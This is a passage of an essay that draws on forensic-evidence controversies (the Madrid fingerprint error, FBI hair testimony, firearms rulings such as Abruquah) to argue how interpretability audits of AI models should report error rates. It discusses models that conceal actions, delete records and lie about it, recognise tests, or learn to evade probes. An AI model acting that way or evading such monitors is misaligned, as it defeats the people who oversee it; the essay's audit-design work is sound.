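The five factors in the table would give five sets with one feature in common and ten with two. Some would be very small. If only 12 of the scored test conversations were coding sessions in Hindi, getting all 12 right would still be consistent with an error rate of 22 percent. Abebe and colleagues accept that very specific demands would rule out all statistical software, so somebody has to decide which features are worth testing. An AI audit has no defence lawyer to do this, and the developer often chooses the tests. The nearest equivalent would be an outside auditor or a regulator.

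A more direct check is possible for AI models. The developer could train a harmless hidden behavior into a copy of the checkpoint under audit, so that the test matches the audit in model family, size and checkpoint, and the auditor could see whether the tool finds it. Finding the planted behavior would not prove that the tool can find behaviors that arise on their own, but if the tool missed it, the auditor would have little reason to trust the tool when it finds nothing in the original model.

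### The Madrid fingerprint

After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, investigators found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner matched it with "100 percent certainty" to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. PCAST recounts that the FBI detained Mayfield as a material witness even though the Spanish authorities could not confirm the match. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, Spanish police then identified the print as an Algerian man's. The FBI withdrew its match, and Mayfield went free after 14 days and received a formal apology.

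PCAST later found fingerprint comparison valid, so the failure lay in how the FBI applied it. The FBI had found Mayfield by searching a huge database. Forensic Resources, a website on forensic evidence, quotes the inspector general's warning that such a search can turn up a confusingly similar print from the wrong person. The examiner then read ambiguous marks as similarities and explained away differences, which the inspector general called "reverse reasoning" from the known print to the one on the bag. A second examiner, who knew the first one's conclusion, confirmed it. Fox News' *No Patriot Act Abuse in FBI Madrid Bomb Probe* reports that the inspector general also found that examiners were probably more reluctant to re-examine the match because Mayfield was a Muslim.

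*Report on the Erroneous Fingerprint Individualization in the Madrid Train Bombing Case* (Stacey, 2005) describes the FBI's own investigation and the changes the bureau made. The FBI had also convened an international panel, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General notes that the FBI Laboratory presented many facts to the panel as settled before anyone had investigated them in detail. The inspector general independently collected far more information. An AI auditor who works from a developer's summary of an incident has the same disadvantage as the panel, and should ask for the original logs.

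### How much case information affects examiners

FBI scientists later looked for reverse reasoning in ordinary fingerprint work. PCAST reports that in more than 90 percent of identifications, examiners changed the features they had marked on the crime-scene print after seeing a known print that seemed to match. In the study's only false match, the examiner had added almost all the supporting features after seeing the known print. Changing the marks is not always a mistake, because a clear known print can help an examiner find a faint detail in the crime-scene print, but a detail found that way is weaker evidence than one the examiner had already marked.

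Experiments on whether outside information biases forensic experts are less conclusive than people sometimes suggest. In 2011, Dror and Hampikian studied a DNA mixture from a Georgia rape case. Two experts who knew that a co-defendant had implicated the suspect had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the mixture. The researchers gave the same data to 17 other experts without that background. Only one agreed, and 12 excluded the suspect. Bias could explain the difference, but so could ordinary disagreement over a difficult mixture. In another study, 19 experts received the same mock case and DNA profiles, and their answers ranged from excluding the suspect to declaring a match.

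In one small experiment at a convention of identification specialists, researchers gave some fingerprint examiners information designed to bias them and found no sign of harm. Those examiners made no false matches in 69 conclusive comparisons, while the group without the information made one in 43. These numbers are too small to settle the question. The argument for hiding irrelevant facts from examiners is mainly that doing so takes little effort and that the Madrid case showed how serious errors can be without it.

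### Turning the remedies into audit procedures

A forensic laboratory can limit bias by giving the background to a case manager and showing the examiner only what the comparison requires. An audit team could divide its work the same way. The manager would know the release date, the developer's past incidents and other tools' results. The analyst who interprets features would receive passages from several models in random order, without being told which model is under suspicion.

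Suppose a model has deleted a customer's records and a certain feature was active just afterwards. An analyst who knows about the deletion may label the feature "covering up", even if they might have written "reports of finished work" after seeing only the passages that activate it. After misidentifying a fingerprint in the Madrid bombing case, the FBI required examiners to document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any known print, and to record later changes separately. Likewise, the analyst should save a label for the feature before reading the conversation about the records, and record any later change and the reason for it.

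Analysts need some context. For example, they can't judge whether a model concealed something without knowing what the user asked. The manager can release such facts in stages, and the analyst can record an opinion at each stage, so that readers can see which fact changed the conclusion.

An independent second reading only helps if the second reader does not know what the first reader decided. PCAST notes that if second examiners receive only declared matches, they can infer the first conclusion from receiving the file. In 2016 it knew of no laboratory that avoided this by also sending them cases with other results. An audit manager could easily mix in such cases. If a language model does the second reading, it should preferably come from a different family than the first reader, and it should not see the first reader's notes.

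Proficiency tests check whether a particular person can use the method. PCAST wants them run by an outsider with no stake in the result, using samples as difficult as those in real work. An analyst who can interpret DNA from one person may be unable to interpret a mixture from three. The most informative tests are disguised as ordinary cases, and the Houston Forensic Science Center already runs such tests on its firearms examiners and chemists. An audit manager could add copies of a model with a planted behavior, and copies without it, to the analysts' work under ordinary file names. This is easier when analysts routinely work without background information, because its absence doesn't reveal the test.

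Audits would differ from forensic practice in two details. When the investigator is an AI agent, each update to the agent's underlying model in effect creates a new examiner, so the manager should repeat the test. PCAST also wants the test problems published afterwards so that scientists can judge how hard they were. Published audit tests might end up in the training data of the next model or agent, so testers would have to retire each set once they release it.

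### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a tool is tested on 60 clean models and 60 with a hidden tendency to conceal their actions. It wrongly flags 6 of the clean models, a false positive rate of 10 percent, and correctly flags 48 of the others, a sensitivity of 80 percent. Suppose also that 5 percent of models like the one under audit have the tendency. These numbers are all illustrative, and nobody knows the real share of such models, which could be far higher or lower than 5 percent.

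Among 1,000 such models, 50 have the habit, and the tool flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 clean ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, are correct. PCAST's formula gives the same answer. *B* is 80/10, or 8, and *R* is 95/5, or 19, so the result is 8/(8 + 19), or about 0.30.

The 10 percent false-positive rate was estimated from only 60 clean models, and its upper 95 percent confidence bound is 19 percent. At 19 percent, the tool would flag about 180 clean models, and only 18 percent of its alarms would be correct.

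An alarm still raises the chance of a problem from 5 percent to somewhere between 18 and 30 percent. That is ample reason to investigate but a poor basis for announcing that the model conceals its actions. If a second tool with the same error rates also raised an alarm, and its errors were independent of the first tool's, the chance would rise from 30 to 77 percent. Two probes trained on the same activations would probably share many errors, so the true figure would be lower.

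### What a clean result is worth

In the same example, the tool clears 855 of the 950 clean models and misses 10 of the 50 affected ones. A model with a clean result therefore has a 10 in 865 chance of having the habit, or about 1.2 percent, down from 5 percent before the test.

This improvement depends on the tool having a sensitivity of 80 percent on the model under audit. Activation oracles found habits in the harder group of small models 16 percent of the time. At that sensitivity, a clean result would lower the chance only from 5 to 4.7 percent, and the auditor could not tell from the result which sensitivity applied. The table keeps the false positive rate at 10 percent and varies the share of affected models.

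| Share of models affected | Chance an alarm is correct (sensitivity 80%) | Chance of a problem after a clean result (sensitivity 80%) | Chance of a problem after a clean result (sensitivity 16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 48% |

If the model has learned to evade the tool, the tool's sensitivity may be close to zero, and a clean result would then be almost no evidence that the model lacks the habit. Running the tool again would not help, because it would probably miss the habit for the same reason.

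An absence claim also depends on how much the auditor looked at. Suppose an auditor checks 12,000 conversations with a perfect detector and finds no concealment. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 4,000, at 95 percent confidence. If the released model has 10 million conversations a day, it might conceal something in up to 2,500 of them. A stronger claim would need a much larger sample, or one concentrated on situations where the model has something to hide. A clean result for concealment is also no evidence that the model lacks other hidden habits the tool was not built to detect.

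### When a missed problem costs more than a false alarm

Criminal courts worry most about false matches, which can send innocent people to prison. Safety auditors often worry more about missed problems, because these may reach millions of users, while a false alarm may delay a sound model by a few weeks.

An auditor in that position should give at least as much attention to the upper bound on missed problems. In the example, the tool missed 12 of 60 affected models, or 20 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 30 percent, which would raise the chance of a problem after a clean result from 1.2 percent to 1.7 percent. An inconclusive result should also count as a failure to clear the model, whereas in court it usually means only that the examiner has no evidence against the defendant.

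The auditor may also want to lower the tool's threshold. Suppose this raises sensitivity to 95 percent and the false positive rate to 30 percent. Only 14 percent of alarms would then be correct, but the chance of a problem after a clean result would fall from 1.2 percent to 0.4 percent. If releasing an affected model is 100 times as bad as delaying a clean one, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a problem is above about 1 percent. A clean result would then be good enough for release only at the lower threshold.

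The more lenient threshold would flag nearly a third of clean models for further investigation, and developers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss all of them. Avoiding false positives should again take priority, as it does in court, when an auditor publicly accuses a developer of releasing a deceptive model or a regulator imposes a fine. The same tool may therefore need one threshold for deciding what to investigate and a stricter one for making accusations.

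### What FBI examiners told juries about hair

Even a sound finding can mislead if the expert describes it badly. In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI announced a review of testimony and reports on microscopic hair comparison in about 3,000 criminal cases. The first results appeared in *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a news release from NACDL, the defence lawyers' association that took part in the review. Of 28 examiners, 26 had made erroneous statements in testimony or laboratory reports.

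The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports that by April 2015 the FBI had reviewed more than 500 cases, including 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony had helped incriminate the defendant. The FBI found erroneous statements in 257 of those trials, or 96 percent. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the testimony contained errors in 33 of their cases. Nine of the 35 had already been executed. In January 2016 a Massachusetts judge overturned George Perrot's conviction, partly because the FBI had acknowledged such errors.

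The 96 percent measures how often examiners overstated their evidence, not how often they matched the wrong hair. In the FBI's 2002 study, DNA contradicted 11 percent of declared matches. An examiner could correctly attribute a hair to the defendant and still mislead the jury about how much the microscope could show.

PCAST lists three kinds of overstatement, and each could easily appear in an audit report. Some examiners said or implied that a hair came from one person to the exclusion of all others. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) explains that hairs are not distinctive enough for this, even under a powerful microscope. An auditor makes a similar mistake by writing, after looking at a few dozen passages, that a feature is active "only" when the model intends to deceive. Other examiners stated a probability that they had no data to support, as an auditor would by calling a model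 "99 percent likely" to be honest. Examiners also cited the number of cases they had worked on and the matches they had made. An auditor would do the same by writing that the developer has used the probe successfully on its last ten models, when nobody knows whether those results were right.

In March 2016 the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Attorney General, recommended against the phrase "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", because it has no scientific meaning and may mislead. PCAST also objected to describing error rates as "zero" or "negligible", to the phrase "100 percent certain", and to claiming that a bullet matches one gun "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world".

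It also described what an acceptable fingerprint report would contain. Jurors should hear how few properly designed studies exist, how high the false positive rate could be according to each study, and that the rate may be higher in real cases. The expert should also disclose any facts about the case that might have influenced the conclusion, and confirm that the print is similar in quality to those in the studies.

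### Rewriting an overstated audit sentence

Suppose a draft system card contains this sentence:

> Interpretability analysis confirms that the model does not conceal its actions from users.

"Confirms" suggests a certainty that no tool can provide, and "does not conceal" covers every language and every task. If the evidence is a clean result from the probe in the example, an acceptable version would be:

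> We ran a concealment probe on 12,000 English chats with the release version of the model, and the score stayed below a threshold we had fixed in advance. In a blind test on models from two other families, the probe flagged 48 of 60 models with planted concealment and 6 of 60 clean ones. Allowing for chance, it may miss up to 30 percent of such models and wrongly flag up to 19 percent of clean ones. We have not measured the probe's sensitivity on this model, in other languages or in long coding sessions. The result is weak evidence that the model does not habitually conceal its actions in English chats. We did not test for other hidden behaviours.

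This version leaves out the 1.2 percent because that figure depends on the invented assumption that 5 percent of models are affected. The National Research Council similarly advised experts on bullet lead not to state the probability that a bullet came from the defendant. Readers can combine the two error rates with their own estimate of how common the problem is, and an auditor could help them by printing a table like the one above.

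The summary of a system card has to include the most important limits of a finding, because many people will read only the summary. One sentence is enough: "A probe that missed one in five affected models in tests on other families found no sign of concealment in English chats with this model." The shorter "We found no evidence of concealment" would be true even if the probe did not work at all. Figure captions and press releases should use the same wording as the summary, because qualifications are most easily lost there.

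## Deciding what evidence to accept

PCAST's advice was not binding. Prosecutors still decided which forensic evidence to offer, and judges decided whether juries would hear it. A regulator or customer who receives an interpretability finding has much the same choice as a judge and can refuse it.

### The Justice Department's rejection

The FBI rejected PCAST's report on 20 September 2016, though it agreed that forensic science needed more research money. It called PCAST's criteria subjective and complained that PCAST had not shown that scientists accepted them. It also said that PCAST had confused evidence about a class of objects with evidence about one object.

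The complaint about classes is hard to sustain, because PCAST had separated the two questions and set class evidence aside. The complaint about acceptance also became hard to sustain. PCAST's central demand was that a method be accurate, repeatable and reproducible. Dr Hamby, a veteran firearms examiner, later agreed under oath that these were the key requirements, while defending his field in a Maryland murder case.

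Federal prosecutors went on offering firearms identifications, so judges had to decide what to do with them.

### Firearms evidence in court after 2016

Courts have accepted firearms comparison since about 1930, when Calvin Goddard began testifying about his work with the comparison microscope. Stuckey (2025) writes in *Abruquah and the Uncertain Future of Forensic Feature-Comparison Evidence* that judges then let examiners testify without much inquiry into their qualifications. Canadian courts have likewise relied largely on examiners' own claims for nearly 100 years, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026).

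Some American judges began to limit what examiners could say after the National Research Council's 2009 report, and a few became stricter after PCAST's. Paul Grimm, a federal judge in Maryland, did both. In 2010 he recommended letting an examiner declare a match but not say how certain it was. In 2018 he let another examiner, Scott McVeigh, say only that the marks on some cartridges were consistent with a recovered gun. Grimm was stricter the second time because he had changed his mind about what the method could support, not because he distrusted McVeigh, whom he praised as unusually sincere and straightforward.

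Other judges have set different limits. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (Garrett and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge in Washington, D.C., who allowed an examiner to say at most that a gun "cannot be excluded". In *United States of America v. Odell Tony Adams* (2020), Judge Mosman in Oregon excluded most of the disputed testimony. A federal judge in New Mexico allowed an examiner to testify after a hearing in November 2023 but ordered the government to narrow what he would say (FindLaw, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*). In October 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed testimony about a potential match, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2025).

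| Court | Year | What the examiner could tell the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court, Maryland (*Willock*) | 2010 | The samples match, with no statement of certainty |
| Federal court, Maryland (*Medley*) | 2018 | The marks are consistent with the gun |
| Federal court, New York (*Shipp*) | 2019 | The gun cannot be excluded |
| Federal court, Oregon (*Adams*) | 2020 | Class characteristics only |
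| Maryland Supreme Court (*Abruquah*) | 2023 | The marks are consistent or inconsistent with the gun |
| Connecticut trial court (*Raynor*) | 2024 | The gun fired the ammunition, to a "reasonable degree of certainty" |
| Oregon Court of Appeals (*Adams*) | 2025 | No identification presented as science |
| Colorado Court of Appeals (*Rodriguez-Ortiz*) | 2025 | The gun fired the ammunition, in the examiner's subjective judgement |
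| Federal court, Florida | 2025 | A potential match |

These are prominent examples rather than a representative sample. The Maryland Supreme Court said in 2023 that courts imposing tight limits were still a minority, and in 2025 Stuckey described its own ruling as the minority approach.

Nearly all these judges restricted the examiner's wording, but none of the phrases they permitted includes a number. "Consistent with" is more modest than "match", but a juror who hears it still can't tell whether one other gun in ten would leave similar marks or one in ten thousand. Likewise, an AI regulator who makes a developer replace "confirms" with "is consistent with" still can't tell how often the same evidence would appear if the developer's claim were false.

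### The *Abruquah* decision

In August 2012, somebody shot Kobina Abruquah's roommate five times in the house they shared in Maryland. Police found Abruquah's Taurus revolver in the basement ceiling, and McVeigh, a firearms examiner, testified that it had fired four bullets and a fragment found at the scene. The trial judge had barred him from claiming any level of certainty but let him state his conclusion without qualification. While the case was on appeal, Maryland replaced the Frye test for expert testimony with Daubert's five considerations and five more from the official notes to federal Rule 702.

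In June 2023 Maryland's Supreme Court ordered a new trial by four votes to three. In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, Chief Justice Fader (2023) called the low rate of false matches in studies by far the most persuasive evidence for the method, but concluded that nobody had shown the rate to be reliable, especially for real cases.

Part of Fader's reasoning concerned inconclusive answers. In the larger Ames study, examiners could say that an inconclusive pair was close to a match. Counting those answers, but no other inconclusive ones, as false matches would raise the false-match rate for bullets from 0.7 to 10.1 percent. That overstates the error rate, because those examiners had not declared a match, but it shows how much the result depends on how much similarity examiners require before declaring one. Fader found nothing in their written standards that told them how much to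 require. McVeigh could not give the smallest number of matching marks he had ever relied on.

The make of gun also mattered. Examiners correctly identified 89.7 percent of matching bullet sets from Beretta pistols but only 56.6 percent of those from Rugers. Abruquah's gun was a Taurus revolver, and the court had very little information about where that make would fall in the range. An auditor who relies on tests of a probe in two model families has the same difficulty judging its accuracy in a third.

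McVeigh had testified at an early hearing that the method's repeatability was "not in question". The study's results, which became available later, showed that examiners who saw the same bullets again chose the same category 79 percent of the time for matching sets and 65 percent for non-matching ones. When a different examiner looked, the figures fell to 68 and 31 percent. Most of this disagreement need not involve false matches, since a change from "elimination" to "inconclusive" also counts. But it conflicts with Hamby's statement that in decades of work in several laboratories, he had never known a second examiner to disagree with the first. The second examiner in those laboratories knew the first one's conclusion, which probably explains much of the agreement.

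Fader concluded that there was an "analytical gap", a phrase from *Joiner*, between the method and McVeigh's opinion. McVeigh could tell a jury that the marks were consistent with the Taurus but not that the Taurus had fired the bullets. The ruling applied only to the evidence the trial court had seen, so better studies could lead to a different ruling.

The dissenting judges objected that a jury could decide how much to trust the examiner. AFTE, the examiners' association, made a similar complaint and added that the court had been vague about what it meant by an unqualified opinion. The criticism about vagueness was fair, and a Colorado court soon showed why it mattered.

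### Rulings from 2024 to 2026

The Colorado Court of Appeals upheld two murder convictions in 2025. According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Supreme Court accepts cases about reliability of gun-to-bullet matching* (2026), the judges distinguished one case from *Abruquah* because the examiner had "qualified" his opinion by calling it subjective. That caveat is honest, but jurors cannot learn from it how often such opinions are wrong. In February 2026, the Colorado Supreme Court agreed to decide whether firearm toolmark analysis is admissible under the state's rules (Colorado Supreme Court, 2026).

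Prosecutors in Maryland tried to reopen the question with nineteen more studies. Stuckey reports that an appeals court rejected them in 2024 because none had measured repeatability or reproducibility and their false positive rates were above 10 percent. That same year, a Connecticut judge considered 21 peer-reviewed studies published since PCAST's report, found error rates well below 5 percent, and admitted identifications. The judge also accepted not counting inconclusive answers as errors. Courts can review many studies and still disagree because they have not agreed in advance on what a study must measure. An AI regulator could avoid this by publishing its requirements before any developer submits evidence.

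Oregon's courts have gone furthest. In *State v. Adams*, in May, Judge Egan (2025) reversed convictions that rested on cartridge cases from a shooting. The defendant was the same man whose federal case Mosman had heard. Egan's court treated the error-rate evidence as neutral and objected mainly that the standards for declaring a match existed only in each examiner's mind. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) soon sent another case back for a new trial, quoting its earlier conclusion that "each practitioner has a different rate of error". It did the same in a further case, noting that the state's Supreme Court had agreed to review *Adams*.

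Differences in examiners' error rates are a weaker reason to exclude evidence than the court suggested. Surgeons' and radiologists' error rates also differ, and a study can measure by how much. The objection is stronger when nobody has tested the examiner in the case. A regulator could address it by asking for test results for the individual auditor as well as for the method.

A new standard also does not help everyone convicted before it. Maryland's appeals court reversed the convictions of two defendants in July 2025 because *Abruquah* had been decided while their appeals were pending. A year later it refused a new trial to a man convicted of second-degree murder. *Maryland Appeals Court Finds Abruquah II Toolmark Ruling Doesn't Mandate New Trial* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the court refused because *Abruquah* came after his verdict and his lawyers already knew that toolmark testimony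 was in dispute.

Judges have begun to reconsider other kinds of evidence as well. French Lee's fingerprints were the only evidence linking him to two burglaries at a New Jersey pizza shop, and the prosecution argued that courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for a century. On 29 June 2026 the state's Supreme Court unanimously ordered a hearing on whether the method is reliable. Pease, Strauss and Goff, in *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*, call the ruling one of the most significant examinations of fingerprints in decades. Connecticut's Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the trial judge had refused to hear a challenge to gunshot residue evidence (Law360, *Conn. Justices Order New Trial Over Gun Residue Science*). In September, Massachusetts' highest court ordered a new trial in a fatal parade shooting because the trial court should not have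 admitted traces of residue found on the defendant (Muyskens 2026, *Mass. Justices Grant New Trial In Fatal Parade Shooting*).

### The 2023 amendment to Rule 702

Judges who admitted disputed evidence often said that its flaws affected its weight rather than its admissibility, so the jury could hear the expert and the defence could point out the flaws in cross-examination. The Colorado appeals court used this reasoning in 2025. A judge who applies it to every flaw never has to decide whether the method is reliable.

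The amendment to Rule 702 took effect on 1 December 2023. Stuckey writes that its drafters were partly responding to judges who let juries decide whether expert testimony was reliable. Jennifer Mnookin, a leading scholar of evidence law, thinks judges have been especially lax in criminal cases. In her view, Daubert raised standards in civil cases, where lawyers regularly challenge experts, while criminal courts often relied on outdated precedents (Tyrrell, 2023, *Expert calls for stronger standards for courts weighing scientific evidence, expertise*).

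Federal appeals courts still disagree about who decides whether an expert's opinion has a sufficient factual basis under the amended rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that wanted stricter screening, describes the split in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp* (2026). It says two circuits always leave such challenges to the jury, while five require the judge to find first that the basis is probably sufficient. On 26 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement.

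An AI regulator can likewise put off judging a method by accepting every finding into the file and leaving a senior official to weigh it. This works only if the official knows the method's error rates and has time to consider them. Someone should therefore decide whether the method is good enough to support the claim before the finding goes into a summary.

### Evidence that a machine produces

Rule 702 is about witnesses, so it doesn't cover a program's output that a party offers with no expert to explain it. Proposed Rule 707 would require such output to meet the same four conditions as an expert's testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. It was still a proposal on 19 August 2026, when Harris (2026) described in *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?* how he uploaded three videos of a fatal collision to Claude and received estimates of the car's speed and stopping distance.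 He asks whether a court could admit that analysis and points out that nobody can cross-examine an algorithm.

Suppose a regulator sued a developer and offered a natural language autoencoder's description of the model's activations as evidence. Under the proposed rule, the regulator would have to show that the tool was reliable and had worked reliably in this case. If an engineer presented the same description as part of an expert opinion, the existing rule would already require this. Neither rule sets a maximum error rate.

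The 2025 *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* has a new chapter for judges, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025). Baker and Hobart suggest asking how someone is using a system and whether its makers designed it for that use. They also say judges should examine each system in its actual setting rather than rely on precedent, partly because the software keeps changing. This is good advice for audit tools, which also change quickly.

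### Whose acceptance should count

Forensic scientists, who know about DNA, and computer scientists, who know how programs fail, both have a claim to be the relevant experts on DNA-mixture software. *When Disciplines Disagree*, an essay by a law student at Stanford, finds that courts "overwhelmingly side with forensic experts", even when the dispute is about software. It proposes treating the two fields as separate communities that are expert in different parts of the procedure.

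A federal appeals court recently admitted results from the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele in *United States v. Anderson*. The program had calculated that a DNA mixture on a gun was 11.5 trillion times more probable if the defendant had contributed to it. National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026) lists the evidence that persuaded the judges, including 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and a false positive rate of 0.005 percent. The judges thought this testing was enough and denied the defendant access to the source code.

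TrueAllele has much better evidence behind it than any interpretability tool does. But its maker has been closely involved in much of its published testing, and an overall false positive rate may not apply to the DNA mixture in a particular case.

DeVito and Jurs propose stricter rules in *Scientific Models and Computer Tiers*. They would admit results from secret programs only after experts had examined the code and data, and would refuse evidence from systems that nobody can explain, such as many neural networks. They found only one ruling that forced a DNA-software company to disclose its code, and many that did not.

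Their proposal would go too far if applied to audits, because it would rule out activation oracles and natural language autoencoders for being neural networks. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison once researchers had measured how often it was wrong, and an opaque audit tool can be accepted on the same basis. Access to the tool's code and training data is still useful because it lets outsiders look for the causes of errors and design harder tests.

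In *Abruquah*, firearms examiners overwhelmingly accepted their own method, but the scientists who had reviewed it were critical. Fader counted both groups and treated acceptance as a neutral factor. He gave real weight to the examiners' experience but would not rely only on people who depend on a method "for [their] livelihood".

Nobody has settled whose acceptance should count for interpretability. Interpretability researchers can judge whether someone ran a tool correctly. Statisticians can better judge whether the error rates come from a sound study, and people who investigate real AI incidents can say whether the planted behaviours resemble the ones that matter. A regulator should want all three groups, including some people who neither build the tool nor work for the developer. A vote among interpretability researchers would be a poor substitute, although they seem more willing than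 firearms examiners were to criticise their own methods.

### Who can demand or refuse evidence about AI models

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and if necessary restrict the model or take it off the market. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This requirement comes close to the old Frye test, because specialists will largely decide what counts as the state of the art, and the best available tool may still be a bad one.

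*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compares the Act with NIST's voluntary risk framework and a Chinese national standard. All three call for documented evidence from evaluations, but none requires a particular academic benchmark. This leaves room for better methods to develop, but also for a developer to document a weak method thoroughly.

The Act covers validity in more detail for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point to the Act's requirements on accuracy and on stating what the data are supposed to measure in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. These requirements apply to the AI system, not the tools auditors use on it, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. NIST's guidance explicitly includes checking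 whether a system measures what it is claimed to measure and whether the result applies in a new setting. An auditor could check a probe in the same two ways, but the guidance is voluntary.

In the United States, much depends on what developers agree to. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators and OpenAI had promised to do the same. An evaluator inside a company can ask for logs and activations that the public never sees, but can't stop a release unless the company or a law grants that power. As reported, neither commitment includes an accuracy requirement for the evaluators' methods.

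California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Enrolment could help people find out who audited a model and complain about misconduct. But judges could not tell how often the firearms examiners in these cases were wrong, even though the examiners had training, certificates and accredited laboratories.

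Mukundan and colleagues propose a document that a regulator could adopt more directly. An institution would prepare a "Validity Case" for each claim it relies on, stating the evidence, the assumptions and the uses the evidence supports. The document would also say what happens if the justification fails, for example that the institution must narrow the use or reconsider past decisions. They designed it for claims about people, such as job applicants, but it would suit claims about models just as well.

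### Four policies for interpretability evidence

A regulator who has no validity standard to apply could choose among four policies. The table compares what each one lets an official do.

| Policy | Effect of a clean result | Effect of an alarm | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse untested methods | None | None | The official ignores a real warning |
| Accept them as leads only | None | Starts an investigation | Somebody later cites the clean result as proof |
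| Accept them with stated error rates | Lowers the estimated chance of a problem | Raises the estimated chance of a problem | The rates may not apply to this model |
| Accept them for a fixed term during testing | Allows limited use until a set date | Starts an investigation and may end the term early | The official keeps extending the term |

**Refusing untested methods** is easy to administer and gives developers a strong reason to pay for tests. There is a precedent in the EU AI Act, which bans most systems that infer workers' or students' emotions from biometric data and cites the scientific limits of such systems. Refusal makes most sense when an official wants to fine a developer or accuse it publicly, and less sense for an early warning, which takes little effort to check.

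Accepting findings **only as leads** preserves those warnings and suits a very new tool. This limit is hard to maintain, because a finding that starts as a lead can later appear in a system card as one of several reasons for confidence, and readers won't know that nobody confirmed it.

A policy of **stated error rates** comes closest to treating interpretability evidence like a medical test. Officials can weigh the harm of a missed problem against the harm of a false alarm and act accordingly. But the stated rate can seem more relevant than it is. In Abruquah's case, the jury would have heard an error rate from studies of Berettas and Rugers, although the gun was a Taurus.

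Under a **fixed term**, approval ends on a set date unless the developer produces the required tests. In the courts, by contrast, a method stayed admissible until somebody challenged it successfully. The policy will fail if officials renew the approval every time, and they may well be tempted to once thousands of people use the model. The original approval should therefore state the tests, the pass mark and the expiry date.

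### If behavioural tests are no better

Supporters of interpretability could object that a strict standard would be unfair and even dangerous. If officials reject an imperfect probe, they will rely on tests that only prompt the model, and those may be just as unreliable. A model that recognises a test can behave well just to pass it, and reading its activations is one of the few ways to notice this.

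Li and colleagues give this objection some support. They studied audits that check a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) by altering its questions. A change in formatting should not affect a model's score, while a change in meaning may be expected to. They applied this check to five safety benchmarks and two small open models, using 200 questions from each benchmark, and recorded everything that went wrong in their own software.

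In one case, the program relabelled the answer options, but the part that scored the model never received the new labels. This happened to every relabelled question in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and in BBQ, which tests for social bias. The scores would have looked perfectly stable because the questions being scored had not changed. A check on a different part of the software had found only 0.2 and 1.8 percent of questions unchanged.

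In another case, the software could read only 44 percent of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. While fixing an earlier fault, the researchers introduced a new one that made some effects appear to be exactly zero, and they noticed it only when they looked at the raw scores.

Even with correct software, the audit's main measure would have been ambiguous on BBQ. It gave higher scores to benchmarks on which a change in meaning changed the answers. But a fair model should give the same kind of answer on BBQ whichever social group the question mentions, so a low score could mean either that the benchmark was broken or that the model was fair.

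Li and colleagues' study shows that a neat table of behavioural results can come from software that never ran the intended test. It can't show how common such faults are in other audits, because it involved only two models and one research team. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark produced a result that Li and colleagues would call confirmed, but none could have, because two of their six checks were still only proposals. That outcome therefore can't be used to estimate how many benchmarks are bad.

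There is good reason to apply the same standard to behavioural and interpretability evidence, but not to lower it for interpretability. Two methods with unknown error rates may agree and both be wrong. A behavioural test has one advantage when it finds a problem, because a transcript of a model deleting a file and lying about it is direct evidence that the model can do this. When the test finds no problem, it has no such advantage, and an official should ask how often it misses a planted problem, just as with a probe.

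The objection is right that if officials asked only interpretability researchers for error rates, they would reward developers for using older tests that nobody has checked. This matters because developers already have many behavioural results to offer.

### One decision under each policy

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI agent to update claimants' records without a clerk approving each change. The figures in this example are invented. The developer offers a clean result from the concealment probe described earlier. In tests on models from other families, the probe caught 48 of 60 affected models and wrongly flagged 6 of 60 clean ones. The agency assumes, as before, that 5 percent of such models habitually conceal their actions, and judges that removing the clerks' approval from one that does would be 50 times as bad as keeping it for one that doesn't. It should therefore remove the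 approval step only if the chance of concealment is below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent.

If the agency refuses untested methods and counts this probe as untested on the new model, its estimate stays at 5 percent and it keeps the clerks, which is safe. But it would also have had to ignore an alarm from the probe, when the chance of a problem might have been 30 percent.

The clerks also stay if the agency accepts the probe's results only as leads, because a clean result gives investigators nothing to follow. If the probe had raised an alarm, investigators would have checked the server records to compare what the agent did with what it reported. For this agency, a leads-only policy is at least as good as refusal in both cases, apart from the extra work of investigating false alarms.

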